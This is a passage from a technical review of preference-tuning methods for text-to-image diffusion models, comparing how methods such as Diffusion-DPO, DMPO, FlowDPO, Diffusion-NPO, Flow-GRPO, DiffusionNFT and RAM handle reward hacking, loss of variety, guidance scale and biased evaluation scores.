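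Kang and colleagues also checked whether the tuned model's denoising errors rank the two images in a pair correctly. On 5,000 validation pairs, their model's rankings matched the human label 60.1% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the released Diffusion-DPO model, which is no better than guessing. The moving reference seems to help the model learn the preferences themselves, though its rankings are still far from reliable.

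### Reward hacking and loss of variety

A model that moves far from its reference may score higher while its images get worse, which is known as reward hacking. It may also produce nearly the same image every time. *SEE-DPO* (Shekhar, Singh and Zhang, 2024) reports both problems on Stable Diffusion 1.5. During prolonged training with D3PO, the reward kept rising as the images became noisy and repetitive. With SPO, the reward dropped and stayed low.

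Both methods train on newly generated images from only 4,000 prompts. Diffusion-DPO, trained on the much larger Pick-a-Pic dataset, did not show this early overfitting, and Shekhar and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of data.

Their remedy adds a reward for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, to the usual objective. With weight $\gamma$, the ideal solution becomes

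$$p^*(x\mid c) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)^{1/(1+\gamma)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(c,x)}{\beta(1+\gamma)}\right).$$

The exponent flattens the reference distribution. The reference model in the earlier example draws a cartoon once in 10,000 images. At $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 3$, the exponent alone reduces the odds against a cartoon from about 10,000 to 1 to about 10 to 1. If the cartoon's reward is 3 higher, cartoons make up about 17% of the output, compared with 0.2% without the entropy term.

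In the Diffusion-DPO version, the change amounts to a smaller role for the reference:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\big[(1+\gamma)(e^w - e^l) - (e^w_{\text{ref}} - e^l_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)\Big],$$

where $e_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's denoising error.

The entropy itself probably does not produce the benefit. A standard diffusion sampler adds a fixed amount of noise at each step, so the entropy of the complete denoising path is the same whatever the network predicts, and rewarding it cannot favour one model over another.

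The practical loss no longer has a margin of zero at the start of training, a change that the derivation omits. With $\beta T = 2{,}000$ and $\gamma = 3$, a pair starts at a scaled margin of −60 and gets full weight if the preferred image's error is 0.01 higher than the dispreferred image's. If it is 0.01 lower, the pair starts at +60 and has almost no influence. Training may therefore concentrate on pairs in which people chose the more detailed image, since detail is hard to denoise.

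To measure variety, Shekhar and colleagues generated a base image and ten more images for each of 500 prompts. Larger pixel differences and lower structural similarity indicate more variety.

| Training | PickScore | ImageReward | Pixel difference | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.375 | 0.210 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 20.79 | 0.14 | 0.374 | 0.241 |
| Diffusion-DPO with entropy term | 21.01 | 0.33 | 0.430 | 0.206 |
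| D3PO | 20.31 | −0.21 | 0.246 | 0.419 |
| D3PO with entropy term | 20.59 | 0.00 | 0.305 | 0.318 |
| SPO | 20.92 | 0.19 | 0.445 | 0.167 |
| SPO with entropy term | 21.30 | 0.59 | 0.438 | 0.158 |

The pixel difference between D3PO's images fell by about a third, and the entropy term restored nearly half of that loss. Diffusion-DPO lost almost none, though its images became somewhat more similar in structure. Preference training therefore does not inevitably reduce variety. The loss was worst for D3PO, which trained on its own output, evaluated by a reward model.

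Shekhar and colleagues write that their models beat their counterparts on every diversity measure, but adding the entropy term slightly lowered SPO's pixel difference. Pixel measures are also a poor guide to variety, since stronger contrast or random artefacts can raise the difference between two images of the same scene. Ten participants rated the images from the new models as more varied, by at least 6%. The quality gains are also confounded, because Shekhar and colleagues tuned both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for their versions but left the original methods at their default settings.

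### Averaging over modes or settling on one

Li and colleagues, who developed DMPO, trace part of the problem to the direction of the KL divergence. The forward divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\|p_\theta)$, averages over the outputs of the ideal model $p^*$ and penalises the tuned model for missing any of them. The reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\|p^*)$, averages over the tuned model's outputs and penalises those that are unlikely under $p^*$. Both are zero when the models agree, but if the tuned model cannot match $p^*$, minimising the forward divergence tends to make it cover every mode (a region of high probability), while minimising the reverse tends to concentrate it on one.

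They illustrate this in two dimensions. The preferred data come from two round Gaussian clouds with variance 1, 60% from one centred at (4.3, 4.3) and 40% from one at (1.8, 1.8). The dispreferred data come from a cloud at (4.5, 0.8). If a model could produce only one round cloud, minimising the forward divergence would place its centre at the average of the preferred data, (3.3, 3.3), where the density is less than half that at the larger mode. Minimising the reverse divergence would favour a centre close to (4.3, 4.3).

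Li and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on a cloud centred at (3, 3), then tuned it with each loss and drew 2,000 samples. Diffusion-DPO avoided the dispreferred region but spread its samples fairly evenly, while DMPO concentrated on the larger mode. A diffusion model can represent two clouds, so limited capacity does not obviously explain the difference.

The example also shows a drawback of settling on one mode. If the two clouds represent the tastes of two groups of users, DMPO mostly serves the 60% group and neglects the 40% group.

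The theory linking DPO to the forward divergence requires a large number of samples per prompt, all drawn from the reference model. The proof that DMPO follows the same gradient as RLHF makes the same assumption and also sets $\beta = 1$. Training on Pick-a-Pic pairs does not meet these conditions. For a pair with scaled margin $u$, the DMPO loss is

$$\sigma(u)\log\frac{\sigma(u)}{1-\alpha} + \sigma(-u)\log\frac{\sigma(-u)}{\alpha},$$

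where $\alpha$ is a small target probability for the dispreferred sample. The loss is lowest at $u = \log((1-\alpha)/\alpha)$, or 4.6 for $\alpha = 0.01$. The next table compares how strongly the two losses push the scaled margin upward.

| Scaled margin | DPO | DMPO, $\alpha = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 4.6 | 0.01 | 0 |

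DMPO stops widening the margin at a finite value, and it largely stops correcting pairs that the model ranks strongly against the label. Leaving those pairs uncorrected could help when their labels are mistakes, but it also reduces the influence of minority tastes.

Conservative DPO with $\omega = \alpha$ has the same best margin as DMPO but uses the forward divergence. Comparing the two would isolate the effect of the divergence's direction, but Li and colleagues compare DMPO with plain DPO, which has no finite best margin. The table below gives their results on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts.

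| Model | PickScore: untuned | Diffusion-DPO | DMPO | ImageReward: untuned | Diffusion-DPO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 0.2066 | 0.2106 | 0.2165 | −0.15 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| SDXL | 0.2203 | 0.2256 | 0.2264 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | 0.2223 | 0.2281 | 0.2294 | 0.98 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

DMPO's lead was large only on Stable Diffusion 1.5. For both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, Li and colleagues used the publicly released Diffusion-DPO model, so the models they compared may differ in training settings as well as in loss. When Fu and colleagues tested safeguarded DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, DMPO had no PickScore advantage over Diffusion-DPO.

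Li and colleagues also claim that DMPO makes generated images more diverse. They measured quality and fit to the prompt but not diversity, and a loss that settles on one mode would probably reduce it.

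## Why does the measured gain depend on the guidance scale and the score?

Image samplers usually combine two predictions at every step, one made with the prompt and one without it. Preference losses are normally derived for the first prediction alone, so a tuned model's measured gain also depends on how the sampler combines the two. The gain also depends on the score used to measure it, because each score has its own bias toward certain kinds of images.

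### Two predictions at every step

Classifier-free guidance is the standard way to combine the two predictions. Pretraining leaves the prompt blank in a small share of examples, so the same network learns a conditional prediction $\epsilon_c$ and an unconditional prediction $\epsilon_\varnothing$. The sampler then uses

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + w\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing),$$

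where $w$ is the guidance scale. At $w = 1$ the unconditional prediction drops out, which is sampling without guidance. Larger values exaggerate the difference that the prompt makes. If one component of the conditional prediction is 0.5 and the same component of the unconditional prediction is 0.3, a scale of 4.5 gives 1.2.

In terms of probabilities, the sampler approximately draws from

$$\tilde p(x \mid c) \propto p(x)^{1-w}\,p(x\mid c)^{w}.$$

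When the guidance scale is above 1, the exponent on $p(x)$ is negative, so guidance penalizes images that are more probable without the prompt. If preference tuning doubles the odds of an attractive image under the conditional model, the effect on the sampled images therefore depends on how tuning changed the unconditional model.

| Unconditional model | Odds multiplied by, scale 1 | Odds multiplied by, scale 4.5 |
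|---|---|---|
| Learned the same preference | 2 | 2 |
| Unchanged | 2 | 23 |
| Learned the reverse preference | 2 | 256 |

Ordinary preference training probably falls between the first two rows. Tee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diffusion Negative Preference Optimization Made Simple* that existing methods often apply the same objective to both predictions. Even when they don't, the two predictions share parameters.

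### Rankings that change with the scale

Han and colleagues, who developed FlowCPO, evaluated Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at three guidance scales. These are the PickScores, multiplied by 100, after training on in-domain pairs chosen for general preference.

| Training | Scale 1.0 | Scale 3.0 | Scale 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.51 | 22.28 | 22.34 |
| RFT | 21.91 | 22.60 | 22.57 |
| FlowDPO | 20.72 | 22.76 | 22.89 |
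| FlowCPO | 22.48 | 22.94 | 22.67 |

Without guidance, RFT gains 1.40 over the untuned model and FlowDPO gains only 0.21. At a guidance scale of 4.5, FlowDPO gains 0.55 and RFT gains 0.23, which moves FlowDPO from last of the three methods to first. Chance does not explain the reversal, because the standard deviations across five runs are about 0.02 or less.

RFT may have learned the effect of guidance from its training images, because Han and colleagues generated the pairs at a guidance scale of 4.5. A model that learns to reproduce such images with its conditional prediction alone will produce images that look partly guided even at a scale of 1, and will gain less when the scale is raised. FlowDPO compares two images that were both made with guidance, and much of the effect they share should therefore cancel.

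The diversity results are compatible with this account. Han and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set contains, on eight images per prompt. Guidance lowered the untuned model's score from 2.28 to 1.77. Without guidance, RFT lowered it to 1.97 and raised PickScore, much as mild guidance would. But FlowDPO lowered the Vendi score further, to 1.87, and hardly raised PickScore, so lower diversity alone is weak evidence that training has absorbed guidance. A direct test would be to repeat the training on pairs generated at a guidance scale of 1.

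Another possible explanation is that FlowDPO damaged the conditional prediction and guidance repaired some of the damage. Without guidance, the FlowDPO-tuned model scored 0.04 on GenEval, compared with 0.24 for the untuned model. At a guidance scale of 4.5, it scored 0.46, still well below the untuned model's 0.63.

FlowDPO may also have changed the conditional prediction more than the unconditional one, in which case guidance would have multiplied the difference. Han and colleagues do not report the two predictions separately. Choosing checkpoints by validation score could also contribute. If the validation images were generated with guidance, this step favoured models that work well with it.

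These explanations can all be partly right, and the experiments do not separate them. FlowDPO also does not always need guidance to show gains. When Han and colleagues trained for text rendering, FlowDPO raised accuracy by 0.39 at a guidance scale of 1 and by 0.16 at 4.5, the opposite of the pattern for PickScore.

One fairer comparison is to score each method at its best guidance scale. FlowCPO then scores 22.94, FlowDPO 22.89, RFT 22.60 and the untuned model 22.34. FlowDPO's score was still rising at the highest scale tested, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

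### Treating the preference itself as guidance

Jiang and colleagues apply the guidance formula to preferences. Their preference-guided diffusion (PGD) samples from the reference model and exaggerates the change that DPO made:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{ref}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{DPO}} - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}).$$

Amplifying the tuned model's change from its reference by a factor of $w$ would be roughly the same as dividing $\beta$ by $w$ after training if the tuned model had reached DPO's ideal solution. In practice the tuned model has barely moved, because Jiang and colleagues deliberately train with an effective learning rate about a twentieth of the original Diffusion-DPO rate before amplifying the change. They argue that a model close to its reference responds almost linearly to changes in its parameters, so the amplified change still uses features learned in pretraining. Long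 training can move the model out of this nearly linear region and cause overfitting.

Their second method, contrastive PGD (cPGD), avoids the DPO loss altogether. It fine-tunes one copy of the model on the preferred images and another on the dispreferred ones, both with the ordinary denoising loss, and samples with

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{ref}} + w\,(\epsilon_{+} - \epsilon_{-}).$$

Neither copy is trained to increase an error, so training avoids the ascent that can ruin a DPO run. The repulsion happens only during sampling, when the user can reduce it.

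For a model built from two copies in this way, the DPO gradient has four terms. cPGD keeps the two that fit each copy to its own images and drops the two that push each copy away from the other's images. Its training is therefore not quite a reweighted DPO gradient, although Jiang and colleagues present it as one.

The table gives win rates against the untuned model, averaged over six automatic scores and two sets of prompts. The last two rows use a released Diffusion-DPO model, instead of the untuned model, as the base for sampling.

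| Method | SD 1.5 (%) | SDXL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, released model | 63.8 | 65.2 |
| PGD | 63.7 | 70.3 |
| cPGD | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| Diffusion-DPO with PGD | 66.1 | 74.8 |
| Diffusion-DPO with cPGD | 71.6 | 71.2 |

On average, PGD alone beat Diffusion-DPO on SDXL but not on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The cPGD result on SDXL is more surprising, because SFT on the preferred Pick-a-Pic images often makes that model worse. A likely reason is that both copies drift toward the look of the older generators, and this shared drift cancels when the sampler subtracts one prediction from the other.

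On SDXL, raising the amplification weight improved the scores up to a weight of about 6 and then lowered them, with a smaller drop for models with fewer training steps. Very large weights produced unnatural and eventually chaotic images. PGD also doubles the sampling time because it needs predictions from both the reference model and the tuned one. Jiang and colleagues trained a single model to imitate cPGD's combined predictions, and it had the highest win rates in a three-way comparison, so the extra networks may not be necessary for sampling.

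### Reversed preferences on the unconditional branch

*Diffusion-NPO* (2025) tries to reach the third row of the odds table. It trains a second model on the same pairs with the labels swapped, and uses that model for the unconditional prediction:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{-}(x_t,\varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_{+}(x_t,c) - \epsilon_{-}(x_t,\varnothing)\big].$$

Guidance then steers away from images that people dislike as well as from images that ignore the prompt.

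But guidance multiplies every difference between the two models, including accidental ones. Two models trained separately disagree in many ways that have nothing to do with preference. Diffusion-NPO therefore mixes their weights before sampling:

$$\hat\theta_{-} = \theta_{\text{ref}} + a\,(\theta_{+}-\theta_{\text{ref}}) + b\,(\theta_{-}-\theta_{\text{ref}}).$$

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Tee and colleagues counted how often the negative model's unconditional prediction ranked the two images in a pair in the reversed order. Mixing lowered this rate from 63.8% to 52.3%, barely above chance, yet it raised the images' HPSv2 score.

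For ordinary Diffusion-DPO the figure was 31.9%, so the unconditional prediction agreed with people on about 68% of pairs. Guidance subtracts that prediction, so part of what DPO taught the model works against human preferences during sampling. The mixed negative model mostly removes this conflict but learns little about what people dislike, so its benefit may come from having a neutral model in the unconditional branch. Using the untuned model there would be a simple control, but Tee and colleagues' comparison does not include it. *Self-NPO* (2025) also reports better preference alignment from a negative model with data-free training, which suggests that reversed human labels are not essential.

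### Why the images became blurry

Tee and colleagues wanted the same contrast from one network. They first tried applying the DPO loss to the conditional prediction with the original labels and to the unconditional prediction with the labels swapped. As training continued, the images became blurrier and lost contrast and fine detail, and the estimated likelihood of the preferred images fell relative to the reference model.

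They attribute the blur to two effects that reinforce each other. DPO can widen a margin by making both images less likely, and here the two branches also pull shared parameters in opposite directions. The network then averages between them, which removes detail. The blur was visible in the images, so the evidence does not come from the denoising errors alone.

Their remedy, Diff-SNPO, adapts a bounded DPO loss from language models. For the dispreferred image, it replaces the tuned model's probability with a mixture:

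$$p_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\,p_\theta + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{ref}}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$, the mixture cannot fall below a tenth of the reference probability, so making the dispreferred image less likely can add at most $\log 10$, or 2.3, to the unscaled margin. Any further increase must come from the preferred image. The relative weight of the push on the dispreferred image also falls, from 0.9 at the start to 0.55 when the image is 7 times less likely and 0.06 when it is about 150 times less likely. On the unconditional branch the roles are reversed, so the loss favors the image that people disliked.

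The blurring disappeared with this loss. Setting $\lambda$ to 1, which restores the first attempt, clearly lowered both HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. The smaller values tested gave similar results. The table shows scores on Pick-a-Pic test prompts, with PickScore multiplied by 100.

| Training | SD 1.5 PickScore | SD 1.5 ImageReward | SDXL PickScore | SDXL ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.64 | 0.12 | 22.13 | 0.76 |
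| Diffusion-DPO | 21.01 | 0.30 | 22.59 | 0.98 |
| Bounded loss, ordinary labels | 21.15 | 0.32 | 22.36 | 0.99 |
| Diffusion-NPO | 21.46 | 0.38 | 22.67 | 0.98 |
| Diff-SNPO | 22.24 | 0.69 | 22.69 | 1.01 |

The bounded loss by itself was only slightly better than Diffusion-DPO. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, nearly all of Diff-SNPO's advantage came from the reversed labels on the unconditional branch. On SDXL, the advantage over Diffusion-NPO almost disappeared. Tee and colleagues attribute this to the data, since many preferred images in Pick-a-Pic look worse than the images SDXL generates.

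### Scores that reward strong guidance

A reversed unconditional branch makes guidance stronger at the same nominal scale. Tee and colleagues sampled most of their models at a guidance scale of 7.5, but used the released settings for methods that change the sampler. They judged the images by automatic scores. If those scores favour strong guidance, part of the measured gain could come from that bias.

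*Guidance Matters* (2026) reports that HPSv2 and ImageReward gave higher scores at large guidance scales, and that HPSv2 continued to do so over a wide range even after image quality had begun to decline. To demonstrate the problem, the paper builds a sampling method that raises preference scores considerably under the usual protocol but produces no better images than ordinary guidance. It recommends comparing methods at the same effective scale, which is the scale at which ordinary guidance would be equally strong.

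That work concerns sampling methods, but the same check suits preference training. A tuned model should beat the untuned model at every reasonable scale, not just at the one used for both. FlowDPO passes a limited version of this test on PickScore. The untuned model gained only 0.06 between scales 3.0 and 4.5, so a further increase would be unlikely to raise its score from 22.34 to FlowDPO's 22.89. Jiang and colleagues also have some evidence that the gain is not just the effect of stronger guidance, since PGD and cPGD could raise the scores of Diffusion-DPO while increasing diversity, which strong guidance normally reduces. Diff-SNPO still needs to be compared with the untuned model and Diffusion-DPO at higher scales.

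### When one model chooses the pairs and judges the result

Using the same score for selection and evaluation also biases the measured gain. Han and colleagues used PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIP score to choose both the general-preference pairs and the checkpoint, then reported the same three scores as results.

Suppose a score is the sum of an image's real quality and an irrelevant term, such as a bonus for saturated colour, and that the two vary equally and independently. The best and worst of 16 images then differ by about 5 units on average, half from quality and half from the irrelevant term. Training on these pairs teaches the model to increase both equally. If the same score is then used to evaluate the tuned model, the added saturation counts as improvement, and the measured gain is twice what a score of quality alone would show.

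Han and colleagues recognise the overlap and put more weight on the aesthetic score, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, which were not used to choose the pairs. At a guidance scale of 4.5, FlowDPO raised ImageReward from 0.85 to 1.15 and UnifiedReward from 3.03 to 3.18, so the gain extended beyond the scores used for selection. These other models may still share some biases with the three used for selection, because they also estimate general human preference.

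GenEval is more independent than the other scores, and its results can differ sharply from theirs. The next table gives results at a guidance scale of 4.5 for models trained on pairs chosen by GenEval or by the preference mix.

| Training | Pairs chosen by | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.63 | 22.34 | 0.85 |
| RFT | GenEval | 0.75 | 22.49 | 1.08 |
| FlowDPO | GenEval | 0.81 | 22.31 | 1.13 |
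| FlowCPO | GenEval | 0.82 | 21.94 | 0.92 |
| RFT | Preference scores | 0.70 | 22.57 | 1.11 |
| FlowDPO | Preference scores | 0.46 | 22.89 | 1.15 |
| FlowCPO | Preference scores | 0.65 | 22.67 | 1.22 |

The model with the best PickScore has by far the worst GenEval score, and the model with the best GenEval score has the worst PickScore. If the prompt asks for three cups, a beautiful picture of four fails GenEval but may still get a high preference score. Han and colleagues measured the preference scores on a separate set of prompts, DrawBench, so the FlowDPO model may have improved on the kinds of scene found there while losing the ability to count objects. RFT improved on both measures whichever score was used to choose its pairs, which suggests that the conflict comes partly from how strongly FlowDPO and FlowCPO push the model away from the dispreferred images.

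### What people can check

Human judges do not always agree with the scores. Participants in the Inversion-DPO study seemed to like Diffusion-DPO less than untuned SDXL, even though Diffusion-DPO had the higher PickScore. On SDXL, the benefit of FiFA's selected pairs was clearer in annotators' judgments than in the PickScores. Neither study varied the guidance scale.

People's overall preferences are also biased, and some of the scores' biases come from them. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) finds a bias toward attractive faces in human preference data, in reward models and in the images that tuned models generate. Preference models rated the more attractive face higher even when it had visible artefacts. Preference-tuned generators could produce an attractive face even when the prompt asked for an ordinary one.

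A single choice between two images would not reveal this failure if the judges share the bias. It would help to ask separately whether the image matches the prompt and whether it contains defects. Safety also needs its own test. In Tee and colleagues' experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5, training on Pick-a-Pic with Diffusion-DPO raised the preference scores but also raised the measured probability of inappropriate images on unsafe prompts from 0.43 to 0.51.

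## Does training on the model's own fresh samples remove these failures?

An online method generates images with the current model throughout training, scores them and learns from the scores. The images therefore match what the model produces, even after it has moved away from its reference. This removes the two data mismatches of offline DPO, where the pairs come from another generator or go out of date during training. Online training doesn't make the likelihood computable, and it requires an automatic judge because people cannot score thousands of images between updates.

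Online DPO changes only the dataset, so it still uses denoising errors in place of likelihoods. Three reinforcement learning methods for flow-matching models handle the likelihood differently.

### Flow-GRPO: a probability for every sampling step

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method for language models. It uses the random version of the sampler from the FlowDPO derivation, with noise strength $g(t) = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, so that the probability of each sampling step can be computed.

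One round of training has four steps:

1. The model generates a group of images for one prompt and saves the noisy image at every step.
2. A reward function scores the finished images. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives each image an advantage $A$. If two of four images earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0, the advantages are +1 and −1.
3. For each saved step, the method computes the ratio $\rho_t$ of the step's density under the current weights to its density under the weights that generated it.
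4. Training then maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}).$$

The clipping removes any incentive to change a step's probability by more than a small factor in one round.

Policy-gradient training on fresh samples does not require the likelihood of a finished image. The gradient of the expected reward is the average of the reward times the gradient of the denoising path's log-probability, and the path is known because the model has just generated it. Offline DPO has only the stored images, so it has to approximate the path that produced each one. The KL penalty in Flow-GRPO still compares paths, so it is an upper bound on the divergence between the trained and reference models' image distributions.

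On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95 and the accuracy of rendered text from 0.59 to 0.92. The improvement extended to kinds of object that were absent from training, on which GenEval rose from 0.64 to 0.90 in a separate test. Training on scenes with two to four objects also raised accuracy on scenes with five or six, from 0.13 to 0.48.

The main drawback is the time spent sampling. Liu and colleagues reduced it by generating training images in 10 steps instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. Training also depended on the noise strength $a$. At $a = 0.1$ the images varied too little and the reward rose slowly, while $a = 0.7$ worked well. Much larger values ruined the images, so they earned no reward.

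### DiffusionNFT: regression on good and bad images

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, avoid step probabilities altogether. Their method can use any sampler, and it stores only the finished images. It converts each image's reward into a number $r$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an image that is average for its prompt. Training then adds noise to the image as in pretraining and minimises

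$$r\,\big\|(1-\kappa)v_{\text{old}} + \kappa v_\theta - v\big\|^2 + (1-r)\,\big\|(1+\kappa)v_{\text{old}} - \kappa v_\theta - v\big\|^2,$$

where $v$ is the true velocity and $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of the model that generated the images. FlowCPO uses the same mirrored prediction on fixed pairs.

For a single noisy image, the loss is lowest when the tuned model predicts

$$v_{\text{old}} + \frac{2r-1}{\kappa}\,(v - v_{\text{old}}).$$

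Suppose $\kappa = 1$, the old prediction is 0 and the true velocity is 1. A good image with $r = 0.75$ moves the target to 0.5, a bad one with $r = 0.25$ moves it to −0.5, and an average one leaves it at 0. As in FlowCPO, each round pushes the prediction away from a bad image only as far as a finite target.

The method needs no likelihood, but its guarantee of improvement assumes unlimited data and a network that can fit any target.

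Zheng and colleagues used DiffusionNFT to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and both trained and tested the model without guidance. Its GenEval score rose from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 steps to reach 0.95 with guidance. They report that DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in elapsed time across four tasks.

In another experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the reward collapsed almost at once when they removed the term for bad images. SFT on a fixed set of good images is much less fragile, perhaps because the model's mistakes do not return as training data. The reward could also collapse when the newest version of the model always generated the images, so they sample with a moving average of recent weights. Their most stable runs therefore train on slightly old images.

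### Reinforce adjoint matching

*Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues, 2026) starts from the optimal solution of the KL-penalised objective. That solution changes how often each finished image appears, but a given image still has the same distribution of noisy versions as in pretraining. The forward process, which is only an approximation during Diffusion-DPO training, is therefore exact at this optimum, and also at the start of training if pretraining fitted the model perfectly.

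Reinforce adjoint matching (RAM) generates an image with an ordinary sampler, computes its advantage $A$ and adds noise to it eight separate times. For each noisy version, the model learns to predict

$$v_{\text{ref}} + A\,(v - v_\theta),$$

with the target held constant while the gradient is computed. Scaling the advantage sets the strength of the KL penalty.

RAM's target looks much like DiffusionNFT's, since both add the reward times a prediction error to an earlier prediction. The main difference is that RAM always takes the earlier prediction from the frozen reference model, so a larger change from that model needs a larger reward to sustain it. DiffusionNFT takes it from a recent copy of the tuned model, and its loss doesn't limit how far the tuned model can move from the original in total.

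RAM avoids using the likelihood by making other approximations. The exact target includes a correction for the KL penalty on the sampler's remaining steps. Estimating that correction adds a lot of random error or requires differentiating along a stored path, so RAM drops it. Except in special cases, its solution then agrees with the ideal one only when rewards are small.

A simplified calculation shows roughly how large the error is. Suppose half of the reference model's images are good, and the reward for a good image is 2 higher than for a bad one. The ideal model would produce good images 88% of the time. RAM's condition gives 81% at the noisiest level, where the network can only predict an average over all images. If the difference in reward is 0.2, both answers are 55%.

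Bergmeister and colleagues tuned a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for each of three rewards. They checked the tuned models on other prompts using ImageReward and DeQA, which estimates technical image quality.

| Reward | Method | Steps | Reward on test prompts | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | – | – | 4.08 | 0.82 |
| GenEval | Flow-GRPO | > 5,000 | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
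| GenEval | DiffusionNFT | 900 | 0.95 | 4.10 | 0.30 |
| GenEval | RAM | 270 | 0.97 | 4.09 | 1.19 |
| Text rendering | Flow-GRPO | 1,200 | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| Text rendering | DiffusionNFT | 100 | 0.96 | 3.01 | −0.97 |
| Text rendering | RAM | 60 | 0.97 | 3.90 | 0.44 |
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO | > 3,000 | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |
| PickScore | DiffusionNFT | 1,400 | 23.29 | 4.13 | 1.23 |
| PickScore | RAM | 300 | 23.67 | 4.17 | 1.36 |

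A training step on GenEval takes 0.66 GPU-hours with RAM and 0.70 with Flow-GRPO. The whole run takes about 180 GPU-hours with RAM and more than 3,500 with Flow-GRPO, because RAM needs far fewer steps. Bergmeister and colleagues attribute much of this difference to RAM's use of eight independent noisy versions of each image, which carry more information than neighbouring steps on one path.

Reusing images cannot explain RAM's lead over DiffusionNFT, which also reuses its images. The RAM paper attributes the lead to the regression target. Guidance is another possible reason. The paper evaluates RAM with guidance and DiffusionNFT without it, because guidance lowers the task reward of the DiffusionNFT models. DiffusionNFT therefore starts from a GenEval score near 0.24, while the untuned model with guidance scores 0.64.

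RAM is not limited to images. *OMatG-flash* (2026) adapts it to a generator of crystal structures and uses their energy as the reward.

### When the reward rises and the images get worse

Online training gives the model many chances to exploit its judge. If the judge doesn't penalize a defect that makes high scores easier to reach, images with that defect get a positive advantage. The next round then contains more of them, and training reinforces the defect again. Liu and colleagues measured this by removing the KL penalty from Flow-GRPO.

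| Reward | KL penalty | Reward on test prompts | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Untuned model | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text rendering | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text rendering | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

The two GenEval models score equally well on prompt following, but image quality collapsed in the one trained without the penalty. The scores don't reflect this because an ugly image can still pass GenEval. Training with the penalty took longer to reach the same reward, and Liu and colleagues stress that stopping training early does not have the same effect as the penalty.

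In the PickScore runs, the model trained without the penalty produced nearly the same image from every noise sample, all in one style. The PickScore rows still look harmless because DeQA and ImageReward score one image at a time and don't measure variety across images.

Training DiffusionNFT for text rendering lowered ImageReward by about 0.39 without guidance, from the −0.58 that Zheng and colleagues report for the untuned model to −0.97. This result looks like the worst case when compared with the untuned model's other reported score of 0.82, but that score was almost certainly measured with guidance. RAM, tested with guidance, fell by nearly the same amount, from 0.82 to 0.44. Bergmeister and colleagues' claim that RAM avoids reward hacking therefore does not hold for text rendering, and they acknowledge that this reward favours legibility over appearance. They note that stopping earlier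 or giving the reward less weight preserves more quality.

Training for one reward can also damage a skill that another reward measures. Zheng and colleagues found that the released Flow-GRPO model trained for PickScore scored 0.54 on GenEval, below the untuned model's 0.63. They trained their own model on five rewards, starting with the preference scores and adding GenEval and text rendering later. It reached 0.94 on GenEval and 23.80 on PickScore, and its score on ImageReward, which was not among the five, rose to 1.49. Combining rewards makes any one of them harder to exploit, but it does not help with a bias they all share.

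### Online and offline training on Stable Diffusion 1.5

*Towards General Preference Alignment* compares online and offline versions of both DPO and SFT, whereas the results above compare online methods with one another. In the online versions, the model generates eight images per prompt in 10 sampling steps. Five scoring models rank the images, and those with the best and worst average rank become the pair. The offline versions use Pick-a-Pic. The table gives percentage win rates against untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the average over all five scores in the last column.

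| Training | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIP | ImageReward | Aesthetic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, online | 40.4 | 46.6 | 55.0 | 53.2 | 59.3 | 50.9 |
| SFT, offline | 73.4 | 80.7 | 56.3 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| DPO, online | 77.4 | 82.5 | 60.0 | 81.0 | 73.4 | 74.9 |
| DPO, offline | 73.3 | 69.8 | 57.1 | 61.7 | 63.4 | 65.1 |

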